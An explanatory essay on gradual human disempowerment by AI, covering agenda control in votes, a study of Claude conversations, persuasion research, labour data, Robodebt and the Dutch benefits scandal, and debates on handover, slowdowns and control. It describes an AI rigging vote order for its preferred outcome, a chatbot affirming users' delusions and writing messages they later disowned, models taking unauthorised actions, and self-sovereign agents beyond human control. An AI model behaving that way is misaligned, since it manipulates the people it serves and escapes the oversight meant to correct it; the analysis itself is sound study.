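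Override rates are hard to interpret, however. A doctor who accepts 99 per cent of an AI's recommendations may have stopped checking them, or nearly all of them may be right. A hospital could test this by occasionally inserting a wrong recommendation and seeing whether the doctor catches it.

### Choosing the options

Boudreaux considers control over the options the subtlest of the three mechanisms, because people don't miss an option they never saw. Even an AI that hides nothing can have great power if it decides the order of votes. Suppose three councillors must decide what to do about a clinic, and rank the options as follows.

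| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Keep it | Move it online | Close it |
| B | Move it online | Close it | Keep it |
| C | Close it | Keep it | Move it online |

Two of the three prefer keeping the clinic to moving it online, two prefer moving it online to closing it, and two prefer closing it to keeping it. An AI that wants the clinic closed can hold the vote between "keep" and "online" first. "Keep" wins, then loses to "close". If the AI wanted the clinic kept, it would start with "online" against "close", and "online" would win, then lose to "keep".

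Voting strategically may not help councillors who understand this. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) models a legislature where one person makes a series of proposals and can adapt each to the result of the last vote. She gets her favourite outcome whatever policy the legislature starts with, even though the voters are strategic and she can't commit to later proposals. The result depends on her having sole control of the proposals, and on a condition about preferences called manipulability, which holds in many realistic settings, such as dividing up money. Councillors who can put forward their own proposals have a good defence, at least while they have someone to draft them.

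In the clinic example, all the councillors are human and any two still form a majority, so an auditor who counted only votes would see no sign of AI control. But if the AI left "keep" off the list, no group of councillors could save the clinic without the AI's cooperation, so the AI would belong to every coalition able to save it. An auditor can use the measures to detect control over the options, but only by counting whoever writes the list as a participant in the decision.

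Moon and Boudreaux recommend minimum levels of human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. The right minimum would depend on how much each area needs legitimacy and the ability to reverse decisions. In the council of five, a rule would have to act before AI systems take the third seat, because after that people can no longer win a vote. As Boudreaux points out, people would then need the AI systems to hand power back. People might also have lost the skills to use it, and removing AI from so many decisions would be expensive.

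The model doesn't show that human influence has fallen anywhere. RAND is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. Results from real institutions would be much stronger evidence than counts of how many institutions use AI.

### What people ask a chatbot to decide

AI also chooses options for people whenever they ask a chatbot for advice. Someone who asks how to answer her partner's message may get one suggested reply and never think of others. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied what can go wrong in such exchanges, using 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from between 12 and 19 December 2025. They have a stake in the findings, since Sharma and McCain are at Anthropic, which makes Claude, and their two co-authors, Douglas and Duvenaud, helped write the 2025 paper on gradual disempowerment.

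One definition treats a person as situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. For example, suppose someone is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might tell her the forest is only scrubland, pressure her into the view that economic needs should come first, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express what she thinks.

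This is very different from losing influence over society. By this definition, even a prisoner can be empowered if he understands his situation and acts on his own values, although he can change very little. Sharma and colleagues also don't count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people need that skill to see the world accurately, make their own judgements or act on them. They compare other losses to forgetting how to navigate by the stars once everyone has satellite navigation. The imagined city's loss of its accountants might therefore not count as disempowering, even though it was one of the main reasons the council couldn't turn back.

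They connect the two ideas through competition. Before people compete with AI working alone, they will probably compete with teams of people and AI. If those teams do better than people without AI, but their work reflects human values less well, more and more economic and cultural work could move away from what people want. The link is plausible, but the study doesn't test whether such teams win or what their work is like.

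A transcript rarely reveals someone's true values, so Sharma and colleagues mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning the potential for a conversation to lead to one of the three problems. A doctor has the potential to disempower a patient because she controls his access to medicine and much of what he understands about his illness, but she may use that control entirely for his benefit. One version of Claude filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable version rated the disempowerment potential of the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

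The rates are approximate. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings were within one level of a human's rating, but that is a lenient standard on a four-level scale, where two levels picked at random would meet it 62.5 per cent of the time. The filter also missed slightly more than 10 per cent of the conversations that had moderate or severe potential or a related warning sign.

Severe potential for distorted beliefs appeared in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The severe rates for value judgements and actions were lower, but still above one in 10,000. In some of these conversations, Claude told users that they were right about elaborate plots against them. In others, it wrote romantic messages for users to send, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait first. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations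 a day would have about 76,000 with severe potential for distorted beliefs.

Signs of actual harm were rarer. About 0.048 per cent of conversations showed someone adopting a distorted belief, sometimes with serious consequences, such as ending a relationship. In 0.018 per cent, users had acted against their own values, for example by sending a message Claude had drafted and then writing that "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a distorted value judgement. They think the real rates are probably higher, because people may never return to the conversation to say they regret something.

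The risk was highest in personal matters. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent about health or about society and culture. It appeared in less than 1 per cent of conversations about software development, which made up around 40 per cent of use. The risk has so far been low in the kind of work where AI is replacing human effort fastest.

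The study doesn't compare these users with people who didn't use AI. Without a chatbot, the same users might have asked an equally biased friend, an astrologer or an internet forum, which can also mislead people. The study also covers only one company's chatbot, and because it looks at each conversation separately, it can't show how months of use affect a person. The rates show that AI can distort people's judgement, but not that people's judgement is getting worse overall.

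### Did it increase during 2025?

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment became more common, with a sharp increase around June 2025, though their share stayed below 10 per cent. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer but fell again towards the end of the period.

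Growing dependence on AI would produce a trend like this, but changes in who gives feedback could too. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about basic errors and 20, or 2 per cent, have worrying potential. If a better model cuts the complaints to 100 and nothing else changes, the same 20 conversations are 3.3 per cent of the 600 that users rate. Sharma and colleagues raise this possibility. They found that a shift towards riskier topics didn't explain the whole increase, because rates also rose within those topics, but users may have become more willing to confide in Claude. The trend is at best weak evidence for the drift.

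Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each of the three problems. They also did so when there were signs that they had already adopted a false belief, but they approved less often than average when they had acted on the AI's advice and regretted it. People evidently find it easier to notice that a message has ruined a relationship than that a belief is wrong.

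This supports one part of Kulveit and colleagues' argument quite well. They worry that a culture that no longer serves people might still satisfy them, so nobody would try to correct it. The ratings show the same problem on a small scale, because a company that used them to find distorted beliefs would look in the wrong places.

Companies also use people's preferences to train AI, so the approval could make the problem worse. To test this, Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering answers and generated 32 answers to each. They then picked the answers scored highest by a preference model, which predicts which answers people would favour. The share of disempowering answers did not change much. Training on a preference model like this may not create the problem, but it doesn't seem to remove it either.

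### Can AI change people's minds?

The Claude users mostly sought approval, but AI can also persuade people who didn't ask it to. Persuasive ability is one of the indicators Kulveit and colleagues propose. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, a preprint from the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real-money donations.

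The donations are important because people often say they have changed their minds when they haven't, but rarely give money without meaning to. The finding makes it more believable that AI could shape what people want, which the argument about culture assumes. It doesn't show that people are losing influence, because a charity that replaces its canvassers with AI still chooses the cause, and both sides in a public dispute could use persuasive AI. The effect on politics would depend on who can afford the best systems and whether voters know when they are talking to one.

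### Firms, young workers and wages

The most regular data come from the economy, but they are ambiguous. The share of US firms that use AI rose from about 18 per cent in November 2025 to about 22 per cent in July 2026, according to Census Bureau figures discussed in *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, 2026). At that pace, four in five firms would use AI in just under ten years. But a firm can count as an AI user even if only a few employees use it to draft emails, and growth like this is as consistent with ordinary technological change as with a loss of human influence.

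Employment data are better evidence of whether AI is replacing people. In August 2026, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen reported that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 per cent below that of their peers. Their title begins *No Widespread Displacement*, so they don't present this as the start of a general collapse.

A rival explanation is that technology companies hired too many people during the pandemic and cut back when interest rates rose in 2022. That would have hurt young programmers most even if AI had never been able to write code. The economists' original 2025 study still found a gap after allowing for shocks that affected whole firms, which makes this explanation less convincing. It doesn't rule it out, because a firm under pressure might cut its junior programmers before its junior salespeople for reasons that have little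 to do with AI.

If AI is the cause, the gap matters more than the number of jobs involved would suggest, because firms that train fewer people now will depend more on AI later, much as Kulveit and colleagues predict. The finding fits their argument better than the adoption figures do. But it also fits an ordinary adjustment in which young people move into other work, as they did when earlier technologies removed entry-level jobs. A few more years of data could help distinguish the two explanations, because in an ordinary adjustment the gap should stop growing once young people have changed their plans.

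Workers' share of US business output has fallen to a record low. The argument predicts a decline, but this one began long before AI could do much office work, so it is poor evidence about AI. Stronger evidence would be the share falling fastest in the industries that used AI most. Rising wages would be only weak evidence against the argument, since wages in Korinek and Suh's model rise before they collapse. Growing demand for new trainees in jobs AI can already do would be clearer evidence against it, because it would suggest that firms still expect to need people.

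### Governments that handed over decisions

The clearest cases of public decisions moving from people to software are older than today's AI. Australia's Robodebt scheme, the subject of a 2023 royal commission report, looked for people who had been overpaid welfare. Its software averaged a person's annual income evenly across fortnights and compared the result with the income they had reported. If the figures differed, the person had to prove the averaged figure wrong or repay money.

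Averaging income over the year gave badly wrong results for people with irregular work. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year and nothing in the second would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, even in the months when she had no income and was honestly claiming benefits. Officials used to look into such discrepancies before demanding money. When they no longer did, the government sent out a very large number of false demands.

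Robodebt used simple arithmetic, not AI, but it began much like the imagined city's benefits system. A government automated a task to save money and lost the employees who might have noticed that a demand made no sense. It ended differently, after people challenged their debts in court. The government conceded in 2019 that it had no lawful basis for demanding money this way, and later repaid what it had collected. The scheme supports the claim that automation removes a protection nobody designed, but counts against the claim that people can't reverse it.

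The Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model to select childcare benefit claims for closer examination. In 2020, the country's data protection authority concluded that the tax authority's use of nationality, including in this model, was unlawful and discriminatory. Officials wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and demanded repayments that ruined many of them. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

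The software had something like the power over options that Moon and Boudreaux describe, because it influenced which families officials investigated. But people made many of the worst decisions. Officials demanded the full benefit back over small mistakes, and for years the courts let them. This weakens the case for relying on human caseworkers to soften harsh rules, because caseworkers were involved and often didn't soften them.

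Sharma and colleagues mention that members of Britain's House of Commons appear to use AI to help write speeches. Politicians have long used human speechwriters, so this alone is weak evidence that human influence is shrinking. The evidence would be stronger if members could no longer explain or defend positions that AI had drafted for them.

In Australia and the Netherlands, people corrected the mistakes using institutions that didn't depend on the software, including courts, parliaments and newspapers. It took years, and many families never recovered what they had lost. A government that also used AI to decide appeals and to advise members of parliament on their investigations might take much longer to discover that anything was wrong.

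## Have safety plans neglected this risk, and what would they add?

Testing new AI models for dangerous capabilities would not have prevented Robodebt, which used only simple arithmetic, or stopped Dutch officials from ruining families over small mistakes. The safety plans of early 2025 offered little protection against slow institutional failures. Researchers may have left this gap because they avoided the subject, or because they considered it and decided other dangers were a higher priority.

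### Why researchers might look away

Kulveit believes that many people avoided discussing this risk. In February 2025, soon after the paper appeared, he wrote that during a year and a half of discussing the argument, intelligent people who would readily debate other ways AI might end humanity had seemed to flinch from this one. A researcher might agree that AI could make human workers unnecessary, then want to debate whether machines would outcompete people at massage, and never discuss what the state would do. Others treated the argument as Christiano's story about influence-seeking AI, or as a "multipolar scenario", a world with many powerful AI systems and no dominant one.

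Kulveit suspects that incentives are partly responsible. The founders of the leading AI companies worried about technical risks and about who would control the technology, not about the macroeconomy. They made their plans when influence over the technology seemed enough, and it is unclear how much that influence would help if people lost power through ordinary competition. Kulveit's example is *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In Kulveit's reading, Amodei discusses biology in detail, including the prevention of Alzheimer's disease, but is far vaguer about the economy, writing that the present arrangement will stop making sense and that society will need to discuss what replaces it.

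Careers, grants and professional networks outside the companies have also developed around technical risk. Kulveit guessed that fewer than ten economists took gradual disempowerment seriously. Research that spans economics, politics and computer science is also hard to get funded.

This is only Kulveit's account, and he admits that he doesn't know what is really going on. Incentives could explain silence about the argument whether it is good or bad, and academics have their own reasons to promote a risk they have named. Comparing the argument to Christiano's stories isn't necessarily evasive, since they overlap. Some people in the field also engaged with it closely, including Greenblatt and Davidson, who gave detailed reasons for disagreeing.

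A technical alignment researcher offered a simpler explanation in reply to Kulveit. The researcher found similar arguments important and couldn't refute them, but had plenty of ideas about technical alignment and didn't know what to do about this problem. As a result, the researcher felt an impulse to dismiss the problem to justify continuing work that was going well. The researcher still planned to continue that work, but thought others should consider switching.

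Researchers can have good reason to keep working on takeover if they have more ideas for preventing it than for preventing gradual disempowerment. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each has a 10 per cent chance of happening, and that 100 more researchers could cut the risk of takeover by a tenth or the risk of gradual disempowerment by a fiftieth. They would lower the probability of takeover by 1 percentage point, but that of gradual disempowerment by only 0.2. However, ideas about gradual disempowerment may be scarce because so few people have looked for them, and the first ten researchers on a problem may achieve more than the next ten on a crowded one. The shortage of ideas can therefore justify keeping most specialists on takeover, but not all of them.

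Others may have found the argument weaker. Someone would reasonably give total disempowerment a small share of the field's effort if they shared Davidson's guess that it is about ten times less likely than the main alternatives, or if they expected better AI to help solve it later. The field seems to have done little about the problem by early 2025, but nobody has shown that avoidance was the main reason.

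### How the argument spread

Attention has grown since then. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, now has a profile of the problem Kulveit and colleagues described, partly addressing the complaint about careers. RAND published its model of human agency in April 2026. In October, CBS News interviewed Kulveit and Jay Chooi, whose company Robocurve tracks progress in robotics. Chooi called gradual disempowerment his top worry and considered it as serious as engineered pandemics.

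Official reviews have found gradual disempowerment harder to classify. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by independent experts with the backing of many governments, defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. The report lists this under malfunctions and links it to misaligned AI. It lists job losses and threats to people's ability to make informed choices under systemic risks.

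Gradual disempowerment doesn't fit well under either heading, because it doesn't require any AI to malfunction and the loss goes far beyond unemployment or poor personal choices. If a government assigned malfunctions to one office and jobs to another, neither office might be responsible for gradual disempowerment.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* does count gradual change as a route to loss of control, and cites the 2025 paper. For the more familiar routes, it describes specific things to track, such as whether an AI can copy itself or resists being shut down. For the gradual route, it recommends better understanding of the process and informed discussion of how to keep people in control of institutions. This fits the alignment researcher's explanation, because even people who accept the problem have few specific proposals.

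Company policies still focus mainly on how models behave. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* describes two from 2025. Google DeepMind's covers models that might undermine human control, and xAI's includes measuring traits that could make loss of control worse, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Tests for sycophancy could help with both takeover and gradual disempowerment, since a sycophantic model is also unlikely to warn people that they are losing influence.

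*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, treats loss of human agency as a separate risk. One anonymous expert argued that cheap, practical controls seldom address gradual disempowerment, but still estimated that they would lower the chance of catastrophe from 10 per cent if nothing changes to 5 per cent. Another expected millions of AI agents to form a system that nobody understands but that everyone depends on too much to switch off.

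### The silent consensus

The argument has also reached the AI companies. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures and a former White House adviser on AI, gave a lecture at Harvard on 22 October 2026 and published a version of it on his blog, Hyperdimensional, in November as *The Silent Consensus*. He thinks the technology industry has many visions of future machines, such as flying cars and nuclear fusion, but no good vision of how institutions will work alongside them.

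He describes a consensus that people will inevitably give up their leading role in the world, or at least that nobody can imagine an alternative that would survive superintelligent AI. Some who believe this look forward to kind machines running things well, while others dislike the prospect but are resigned to it. As in the 2025 paper, this can happen without any AI rebelling, and each decision to delegate can make sense on its own.

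Ball's explanation for the silence is closer to the alignment researcher's than to Kulveit's. He thinks people say little because they have no alternative to offer, even if they sincerely oppose the outcome. His job at one of the leading developers also fits poorly with a theory that explains the silence by company incentives. OpenAI republished his Hyperdimensional essay on its site, but with a note that the views are his, so publishing it did not commit the company to anything.

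He thinks it is a form of denial to reassure ourselves that AI is a mere tool without genuine understanding. He argues that people should stay in charge because they built the civilisation that AI is joining, not because they will always be cleverer. A citizen keeps her standing even if her neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that. This is a good reply to Davidson's comparison of human decision-makers to ten-year-olds, because adults are entitled to run their own lives even when they do it badly. But he doesn't explain how people could keep control.

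Harvard Salient's *Dean Ball and the "Human Chauvinism" Trap of AI*, a hostile account of the lecture, describes how Ball would address the risk. He reportedly wants developers to stop building the kinds of AI that could cause the worst problems. Industry and government would use agreements and incentives rather than outright bans, which might drive development underground as the war on drugs did with narcotics. Knowledge of advanced AI would be limited to a trusted few, perhaps in a nationalised industry. In his hopeful scenario, people would use AI to ask bolder questions and become "a man expanded".

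The reviewer objects that this would create a monopoly, and asks who would get to be expanded once only a few people had the knowledge. Some of the review is guesswork about what Ball meant, but if the summary is accurate, the objection is serious, because his remedy would keep humans in charge by giving a few of them power over everyone else.

### Tasks and governments

By late November, company leaders were arguing in public about whether people should hand power to AI. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* summarises an Axios report that some Anthropic employees associated with Amodei think people will, and should, safely hand over authority to AI. Anthropic disputed this. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, had just written "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI", according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race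 Grow*, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had made a similar appeal earlier that month.

Amodei rejected as absurd the suggestion that he wanted people to surrender their free will. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that the case against autocracy "applies word for word against governance by AI". Autocrats have always claimed to decide faster and better, and he thinks people should refuse such rule even when the claim is true. He distinguished between letting AI govern and letting it do whole tasks, such as driving a car or designing a drug, which he thinks is often desirable.

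Kulveit and colleagues' argument is largely about the combined effect of automating many tasks. The imagined city never voted to be governed by AI, yet its elected councillors ended up with little to decide. A promise to keep government democratic would not prevent this, because the elections continue. Amodei does say he would consider slowing or pausing some uses of AI so that workers could adapt, according to CIOL's *Dario Amodei Defends Human Control Over AI, Rejects Surrendering Decision-Making to Machines*. He also accused other companies of praising human agency while continuing to release products that automate more work, and said Anthropic's approach to automating tasks was not fundamentally different.

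Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, whose author is writing a book against the whole enterprise, argues that democratic control should start earlier, with a decision on whether to build such AI at all. It also quotes Amodei on whether elected representatives could help write Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants its AI to behave. He was open to the idea but wouldn't do it today, because legislation is so slow. That may be sensible for one document, but the 2025 paper describes human institutions being left out for the same reason, because they are slower than the alternative.

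Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, concludes that AI companies mostly know that handing control to AI is unwelcome but have no better plan. Some of their researchers oppose a handover, including Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic and rejected the silent consensus in favour of it. The computer scientist Boaz Barak wants to use AI monitoring to keep people in control, and to keep aligned AI far enough ahead that misaligned AI never becomes capable enough to endanger the world. Mowshowitz points out that this requires limiting the speed of progress, which Barak doesn't know how to do. The only alternative Mowshowitz finds no worse than a handover is not building superintelligent AI.

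### Measuring and limiting

In 2025, Kulveit and colleagues suggested four kinds of response: measuring human influence, limiting AI's role, strengthening people's influence, and learning to align whole societies. None is a full plan, and the researchers admit that they lack a convincing picture of how very capable AI could fit into society while people keep meaningful influence.

Measurement is the easiest to start. Beyond counting how much work AI does, Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations check whether they still have the expertise and institutional knowledge to restore human decision-making. The imagined city could do this by processing a sample of benefit claims without AI once a year. If nobody could finish them correctly, the council would know that it could no longer return to human decision-making. Moon and Boudreaux also suggest that the US National Institute of Standards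 and Technology could include the number of people in decisive groups in its measures of AI risk.

Measuring gradual disempowerment helps only if someone acts on the results. Those best placed to act, such as a council whose costs have fallen, may be benefiting from the trend. By the time the figures are alarming, the people who object may no longer have the power to force a change.

Limits act more directly, such as the rules Kulveit and colleagues mention that require human oversight of critical decisions. Margaret Mitchell, a researcher at the AI company Hugging Face, calls a similar idea "strategic friction". She told CBS News that developers and the organisations using their products should deliberately keep people involved at set points, whereas technology companies usually try to remove every obstacle. This draws people's attention to problems they might otherwise miss and keeps them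 practised at the work.

Friction such as human review slows work proportionally more as AI improves. Suppose an AI takes ten hours to prepare a contract and a manager takes one hour to check it, which makes the job 10 per cent longer. If a later model prepares the contract in six minutes, the same check makes the job eleven times as long. A competitor that skips the check then gains far more than before, and the manager will be more tempted to sign without reading.

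Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits like these are mostly stopgaps and would need international coordination, because a country that imposed them alone could fall behind. They should last longer in institutions without direct competitors, such as courts.

### Strengthening people, and aligning whole systems

Better democratic tools can increase people's influence without restricting AI. Taiwan's government has used Polis, software that sorts opinions into clusters and shows what people in apparently opposed groups have in common. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk in which Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, described it as a kind of vaccine against polarisation. A city could use the same method to find out whether residents who disagree about taxes agree about keeping a clinic open, and present councillors with a position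 that most residents support.

Knowing what people want doesn't oblige anyone to provide it. Anthropic and a nonprofit once brought together about 1,000 Americans to help update Claude's constitution. *Obsolete* argues that companies decide whether and how to use such advice, which makes it little more than market research. A government that still fears losing an election has a much stronger reason to act on what people want.

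Kulveit and colleagues also propose AI delegates, systems that faithfully represent a person's interests and can keep up with negotiations too fast or complicated for that person. A tenant's delegate could read every planning application in her district and object the same day. The main weakness of delegates is inequality, since a property developer can afford a better one than a tenant can.

The last response is the most ambitious and the least developed. Kulveit and colleagues want research on how to keep a society of people, institutions and AI systems working for human ends. Aligning each AI to its user would be only part of this, because AIs that advise their users faithfully can still lead them into an arms race.

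Weyl's talk suggests what a small version might look like. He regards companies, democracies and religions as existing forms of superintelligence, since they can do things no individual can, and he thinks AI becomes dangerous when its designers separate it from the people who would give it feedback. One of his examples is Kaizen, a Japanese approach to manufacturing. Managers gave factory workers selected information about the wider production process, and the workers used it to improve their own work. Because the improvements depended on what the workers knew, managers had a practical reason to keep them involved.

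A factory that involves workers because they help find improvements would lose that reason if AI could find every improvement without them. A society that involved people for the same reason would protect them only while their contributions were useful, unless its laws kept them involved for other reasons. Researchers would also struggle to tell whether they had succeeded in protecting people, because a society that shapes people's wishes can satisfy those wishes while leaving people powerless.

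### Compared with plans against takeover

Measures against takeover are easier to put into practice than measures against gradual disempowerment. A handful of companies build the most capable models, and each can test a model before release and withhold it if it fails. A gradual loss of human influence over society has no equivalent point at which to test and stop, and preventing it involves employers, courts, ministries and millions of users. The table compares how some measures would affect the two dangers.

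| Measure | Effect on takeover risk | Effect on gradual disempowerment |
|---|---|---|
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | Catches some dangerous models early | Little, since a safe model can still replace people |
| Use AI to monitor AI | Finds misbehaviour that no human team could | Adds to people's reliance on AI |
| Require human approval of major decisions | Helps if people can still refuse | Slows the loss of skills and leverage |
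| Stop AI from owning assets | Makes it harder for a rogue AI to support itself | Keeps more wealth under human direction |
| Slow the development of the most capable models | Gives safety research time to catch up | Gives institutions time to adapt |
| Restrict the most capable AI to a few developers | Leaves fewer places to guard | Makes everyone else depend on those few |

The case for the older priorities grew stronger in 2026, when models at OpenAI and Anthropic took unauthorised actions in the real world (Fortune, 2026). Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, as saying that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at maximum speed for much longer. Moving many of the people who understand that work to another problem would be risky while it remains unfinished.

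Gradual disempowerment and AI takeover mostly need different people to work on them. An economist who studies taxes on AI profits would not otherwise be building systems to monitor AI models. The two problems compete more directly for funding and for the attention of politicians, who may pass only one major law on AI in several years. After an incident, a law about dangerous models would be easier to explain than a law about keeping human caseworkers.

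A ban on AI ownership of assets could help guard against both takeover and gradual disempowerment. Axios describes Ball's idea of "self-sovereign" agents, which would operate beyond human control, earn money and buy their own computing power. Such agents could pose a takeover threat, and they would also create wealth that no human directs. A ban would not stop an agent that used a stolen identity or a human front man, but it would hinder other agents and give courts clear authority to seize their assets.

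Better information would also help with both risks. According to Mowshowitz, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, wants governments to require reports on how much of the work AI systems now do in the most important processes. A sharp rise within a developer could be a warning of an intelligence explosion, and would also show how far the developer's staff had handed over their work.

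### Slowing down

The clearest overlap is in calls to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier", which had support from two policy nonprofits and drew more than 1,300 signatures. Truthout's *Big Tech's Debate Over "Open" and "Safe" AI Leaves Corporate Power Unquestioned* reports the letter's warning that companies may be close to automating AI research and could then develop AI faster than society can understand or control. The signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to slow the most advanced development before competition makes restraint impossible.

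In June, Anthropic suggested a global slowdown or pause, saying that "the human role is narrowing at each step" of AI development. Critics in the industry and the US government replied that the company was exaggerating worst cases, according to TRT World's *Anthropic suggests pause of global AI development, warning that 'human role narrowing'*. In September, Amodei argued that slower progress would let safety research catch up and that society needed a say in how the technology is used. These reasons cover both takeover and gradual disempowerment.

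The letter also supports part of the 2025 argument, because the employees who signed it were writing about their own industry. Mowshowitz quotes a writer who found that some people building AI want an outside force to stop them because they feel unable to stop themselves. If competition can keep AI developers from stopping, it could also push a hospital or ministry to replace staff it would have preferred to keep.

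But slowing the development of frontier models would not necessarily slow the handover of human roles to AI. Businesses could keep replacing people with existing models, whose abilities most organisations have barely begun to use. Four days before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, 25 companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, published a letter calling for wider use of open-weight models, which anyone with enough computing power can download and modify. By 3 August it had more than 270 signatories. Governments could act on both letters by restraining the most advanced models while encouraging everyone to adopt the rest. That might reduce the risk of takeover while gradual disempowerment continued much as before.

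Time gained in this way is useful only if people use it, for example to train caseworkers, write rules for human participation and find out which measures of influence work. If they spent it getting used to AI instead, they would lose more skills, and taking work back might be harder at the end of a ten-year slowdown than at the beginning.

### When safety means fewer hands

The two sets of measures conflict most over who should have the best AI. Suppose each developer with a dangerous model has a 2 per cent chance a year of losing control of it, independently of the others. With 20 developers, the chance that at least one loses control in a year is 1 − 0.98^20, or about 33 per cent. With three, it is about 6 per cent. Having fewer developers also makes them easier to inspect and protect against theft, and more likely to keep an agreement to slow down.

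The same change would leave every business, university and government dependent on three suppliers. They could raise prices, withdraw access or decide which questions their models answer. A citizen who wanted an AI delegate to fight one of them would have to rent it from that supplier or one of the other two. Truthout argues that even a managed slowdown could make a small group of companies indispensable, because they would help define the dangers and write the rules.

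A town can run its own copy of an open-weight model, and no company can take it away. But criminals can keep their copies too, and a developer that later discovers a dangerous flaw can't recall the model.

A partial solution is to separate having the technology from deciding how to use it. A few well-guarded sites could hold the most capable models, while several governments, courts and independent inspectors shared authority over them. Amodei told CBS in September that he feared abuse by a single government as much as by a single company. He favoured some form of joint oversight by democratic governments, which he expected to take years to build. Joint oversight would protect the public only if the overseers could understand the models without relying entirely on the companies, and if voters could still remove those who did the job badly.

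Success in technical safety could speed up the handovers to AI. One commenter asked whether safety work is worth pursuing if it leads to a world where power shifts away from most people. A hospital that distrusts an AI keeps doctors to check its diagnoses, and a general who fears that it might malfunction keeps human soldiers. Reliable AI removes those reasons for keeping people. Leaving AI unreliable would be a poor solution, because competition would push some hospitals and armies to adopt it anyway, and people would then face both malfunctions and a loss of power. But each advance in reliability makes it more urgent to decide which jobs people should keep even when a machine can do them safely.
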